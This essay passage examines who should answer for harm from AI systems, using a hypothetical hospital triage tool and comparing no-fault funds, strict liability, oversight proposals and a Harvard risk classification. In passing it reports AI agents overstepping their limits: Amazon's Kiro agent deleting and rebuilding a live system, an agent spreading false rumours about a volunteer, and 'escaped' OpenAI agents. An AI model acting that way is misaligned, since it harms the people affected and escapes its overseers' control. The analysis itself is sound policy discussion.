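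Two Dutch cases show how this might work. Cyclists may ride at most two abreast. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held that when a third joins them, all three are fully responsible, since any of them can easily put it right. But in 1931, when a fourth boat had moored beside three others on a river where only three were allowed abreast, the same court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

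Under Floridi's default, the developer, the hospital, the medical director and the nurse would all be responsible for the delays. He argues that if everyone knows this in advance, somebody is more likely to call for caution. But the nurse resembles the boats already moored, because he couldn't retrain the tool or give himself more time. Excusing him means asking what each person could reasonably have done, which is very close to asking about fault. Floridi accepts that faultless responsibility can be unfair and may discourage innovation.

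His proposal concerns moral responsibility, so it doesn't settle who pays. In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026) suggest a legal counterpart that would presume everyone involved liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. They would also allow partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem without a duty to solve it. A duty only to report would suit the nurse, who did report the problem.

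### What no-blame schemes leave out

A fund that pays regardless of conduct may weaken the incentive to be careful. Economists have looked for this effect in American states that restricted lawsuits after car crashes and had drivers' own insurers pay instead. Elisabeth Landes estimated in 1982 that the change increased road deaths. In 2001 David Loughran found no such effect, while J. David Cummins and colleagues found one. In medicine, researchers found that care harmed patients in 12.9% of New Zealand hospital admissions in 1998, compared with 10.8% in a London study and 16.6% in an Australian one. The studies' methods differed somewhat, but the results don't suggest that ending most lawsuits made New Zealand's hospitals unusually dangerous.

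*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* accepts that collective funds could make it easier for patients to get compensation, but warns that they will deter too little without strong regulators and some means of recourse. For example, the fund could pay the ten patients at once, then recover the money from the developer if an inquiry later found it careless.

Money also leaves some victims dissatisfied. Marie Bismark and colleagues studied injured patients who had complained to New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner, who can find that a clinician breached patients' rights and refer serious cases for discipline. Roughly half wanted changes to protect future patients, about 40% wanted an explanation or apology, and only around one in eight wanted anyone punished. Few asked for compensation, which isn't surprising because it was available elsewhere, but the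 complaints show that a no-fault payment doesn't replace an explanation.

An inquiry can explain a great deal and still disappoint people because it names nobody. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people but chose not to blame individuals, and victims' families were among its critics. The commission said it wanted to give a full account and identify lessons. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) doubts that this was the real reason, since he thinks a full account is a reason to examine individuals. He thinks the more likely motive is the one that one of the commission's chairs later gave, that a list of culprits "would have blown the commission apart".

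Thompson proposes instead to appoint overseers who must monitor an organisation's structure and change it, or recommend changes, when necessary. If they neglect this duty and harm happens again, investigators will know whom to blame. British banks' senior manager rules are somewhat similar. At the hospital, an overseer would have been responsible for noticing that nobody can check a triage score properly in a minute.

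The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which nobody can be blamed for a decision. An airline clerk who tells a stranded passenger that the rules forbid a refund is often part of one, because she can't change the rules and whoever wrote them never meets the passenger. A no-blame policy could become another. If the hospital reports only that "the system" failed, the medical director may never have to explain why she approved the tool.

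In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies says that managers create some accountability sinks to protect themselves, while others arise because organisations make decisions on a large scale. He illustrates the difficulty of assigning responsibility with the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals failed in cold weather. An inquiry might blame the company that made the rocket boosters, poor communication with NASA, NASA's launch policy, or the competition for budgets behind that policy, and all of these explanations can be true at once.

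Engineers at the company advised against the launch, but managers overruled them. Davies wrongly blames the engineers, who he says ignored warnings about the seals. This mistake supports Thompson's view that an inquiry has to look at individuals, even if only to clear those who were not at fault.

### A payer without a culprit

Strict liability, which the EU's new product liability rules use, lies between a no-fault fund and an ordinary lawsuit because it determines who must pay without finding fault. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under the usual American negligence rules, AI developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. The ten patients would have to show that a careful developer wouldn't have used cost as a measure of urgency. Under strict liability they wouldn't have to show this,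 but they would still have to prove that the delay injured them.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that whoever deploys a model should be liable for its actions, as if the deployer had taken them itself. The essay's best argument is that this rewards companies for reducing harm rather than for building procedures that make them blameless. A hospital that has to pay for harm regardless of fault has much less use for an accountability sink.

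However, a hospital that pays promptly might never explain anything. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* raises a different concern, that judges with little technical expertise could shape AI in unintended ways. Legislators can reduce that risk by defining liability narrowly. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, would make only the developers of the most capable general-purpose models liable, and only for catastrophes involving those models, so the triage patients would get nothing from it.

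### A named owner, a tested stop and an outside supervisor

Three recent proposals are meant to add what a stop button lacks. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who write mainly about AI laboratories but include hospitals, want a named person to be responsible for each consequential decision. Before acting, an organisation would record the evidence, any challenge to it, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. In the hospital, the medical director would have signed this record before the first patient arrived.

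They also want organisations to test their power to stop a system, or admit that they haven't. The hospital could have staff switch the tool off for an evening and sort patients by hand while an outsider watches. The drill would show whether the department can cope without the tool, and might also reveal that nurses rank patients differently.

At AI laboratories, an independent supervisor would read the records in full and could halt certain actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to bank supervision, where officials escalate from questions to warnings to orders. They leave each sector to work out the details, including how supervision would work in hospitals. They count a record as accountability only if it can lead to consequences, whoever the supervisor is. The consequences could include compensating the ten patients, but Rosenbacke and colleagues don't say who would pay.

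They take the danger of scapegoats seriously. A review would judge the decision by what people knew at the time rather than by how it turned out, because otherwise officials might behave like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. Yet they also want deployers to record who acted on a system's output and who could have overruled it. At the hospital, the nurse's name would appear 30 times and the director's perhaps once. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may see its benefits more readily than its dangers.

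### Five layers of human choice

Hilbert starts from the fact that a machine-learning system needs an objective before it can learn anything, and that people choose the objective. He then follows human decisions through five layers:

| Layer | Decision in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Objective | The developer chose to predict cost |
| Training | The developer chose past patients' records to learn from |
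| Deployment | The hospital set the cut-off score and allowed a minute per patient |
| Use | Nurses entered details and accepted or overrode scores |
| Continuing care | Hospital staff watched for problems and switched the tool off |

At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility that person bears. Shutting the tool down belongs to the last layer, so it can't provide accountability for choices made at the other four.

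The framework works especially well here because the developer's mistake has a precedent. Hilbert describes a real American health algorithm that used past costs as a measure of medical need, and so gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick white patients. A developer who repeated that choice today could hardly call the result unforeseeable. Hilbert would also presume a product defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, so the company would have to show that it took adequate care. This matters because patients can't inspect the tool.

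Hilbert's treatment of warnings is less convincing. He imagines dice that cause damage if the same number comes up five times in a row, and suggests that a clear warning from the manufacturer might shift responsibility to the user. A developer could put a similar warning about patients with short medical histories on page 60 of a manual. If that were enough, responsibility would shift to the nurse, who had no time to read the warning and no practical way to act on it. Hilbert's own questions about foreseeability and safer alternatives should prevent this, but only if a court also applies them to the developer.

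### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held to account for them. They name the four classes after canines, as Weinstock explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026):

| | Clear owner | No identifiable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: an Air Canada chatbot that offered a customer a discount the airline didn't want to honour | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a volunteer who had rejected its code |
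| High risk | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* gives an emergency-room triage tool as another example of a pit bull, and says that hospitals and manufacturers can be held liable when such systems fail. That shifts attention from the nurse to the organisations, but it doesn't settle how much the hospital and the manufacturer should each pay, or require either to explain its actions.

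The scheme is more useful for systems without an owner. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions, and a bank's website could block any agent without one. He suggests industry-funded pools or government-run compensation funds for harm caused by untraceable agents. These would let a victim of the rumour-spreading agent claim money even if nobody found its operator.

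Even when a system's owner is known, the owner may not answer for the harm. The magazine classes New York's business chatbot as a Pomeranian whose owner remained responsible for compensating people, but notes that the city never had to answer for it in court. It also presents OpenAI's escaped agents as a version of the wolf problem, although everybody knew they were OpenAI's and California has sued the company.

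Applied to the hospital, the approaches give these results:

| Approach | Who explains | Who judges | Who pays | Who might become a scapegoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-blame investigation with a no-fault fund | Staff and developer, to investigators | A separate complaints body, if there is one | The fund | The nurse, if the report calls his checks the cause |
| Strict liability | Possibly nobody, if the payer settles | A court, on causation only | Hospital or developer, depending on the law | The nurse, if the hospital disciplines him to look responsive |
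| Rosenbacke and colleagues | The medical director | An outside supervisor | Not specified | The director, or the nurse whose name is on the scores |
| Hilbert | Developer and hospital | A court | Each according to its share | The nurse, if a warning is enough to shift responsibility |
| Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain | Not specified | A court | Hospital, developer or both | The hospital, if nobody examines the developer's choices |

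### The nurse who reported it

The nurse appears so often in the last column because he handled the scores. People in a moral crumple zone usually handle the system's output in this way. Clinicians already worry about this. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a psychiatrist expected to be held liable for following a wrong AI recommendation, and said the lack of clear law made such decisions "feel like standing on sand".

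Technology companies have blamed the user before. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system in December 2025 when it was supposed to fix a defect, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The permissions were a mistake, but Amazon's rule requiring two people to approve changes had never covered its agents. Medsker and Virmani argue that compulsory human review often serves as a liability shield. The nurse could refuse a score, but he had neither the reasons behind it nor enough time to weigh them.

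Hospitals could settle some questions of responsibility before they use a tool. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* recommends that hospitals document in advance who is responsible for development, local testing, monitoring, training and incident review, and who may suspend the tool. Investigators could use that record to identify who had tested the tool locally and ask them why nobody noticed that it worked poorly for patients who rarely saw doctors.

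Protecting people who report problems, within the limits that just culture sets, would also help. The tool stopped after three weeks and 50 patients because the nurse reported a problem. If the hospital disciplines him for the 30 scores he accepted, the next nurse who sees a pattern will have a good reason to keep quiet, and the next faulty tool may run much longer before anyone switches it off.
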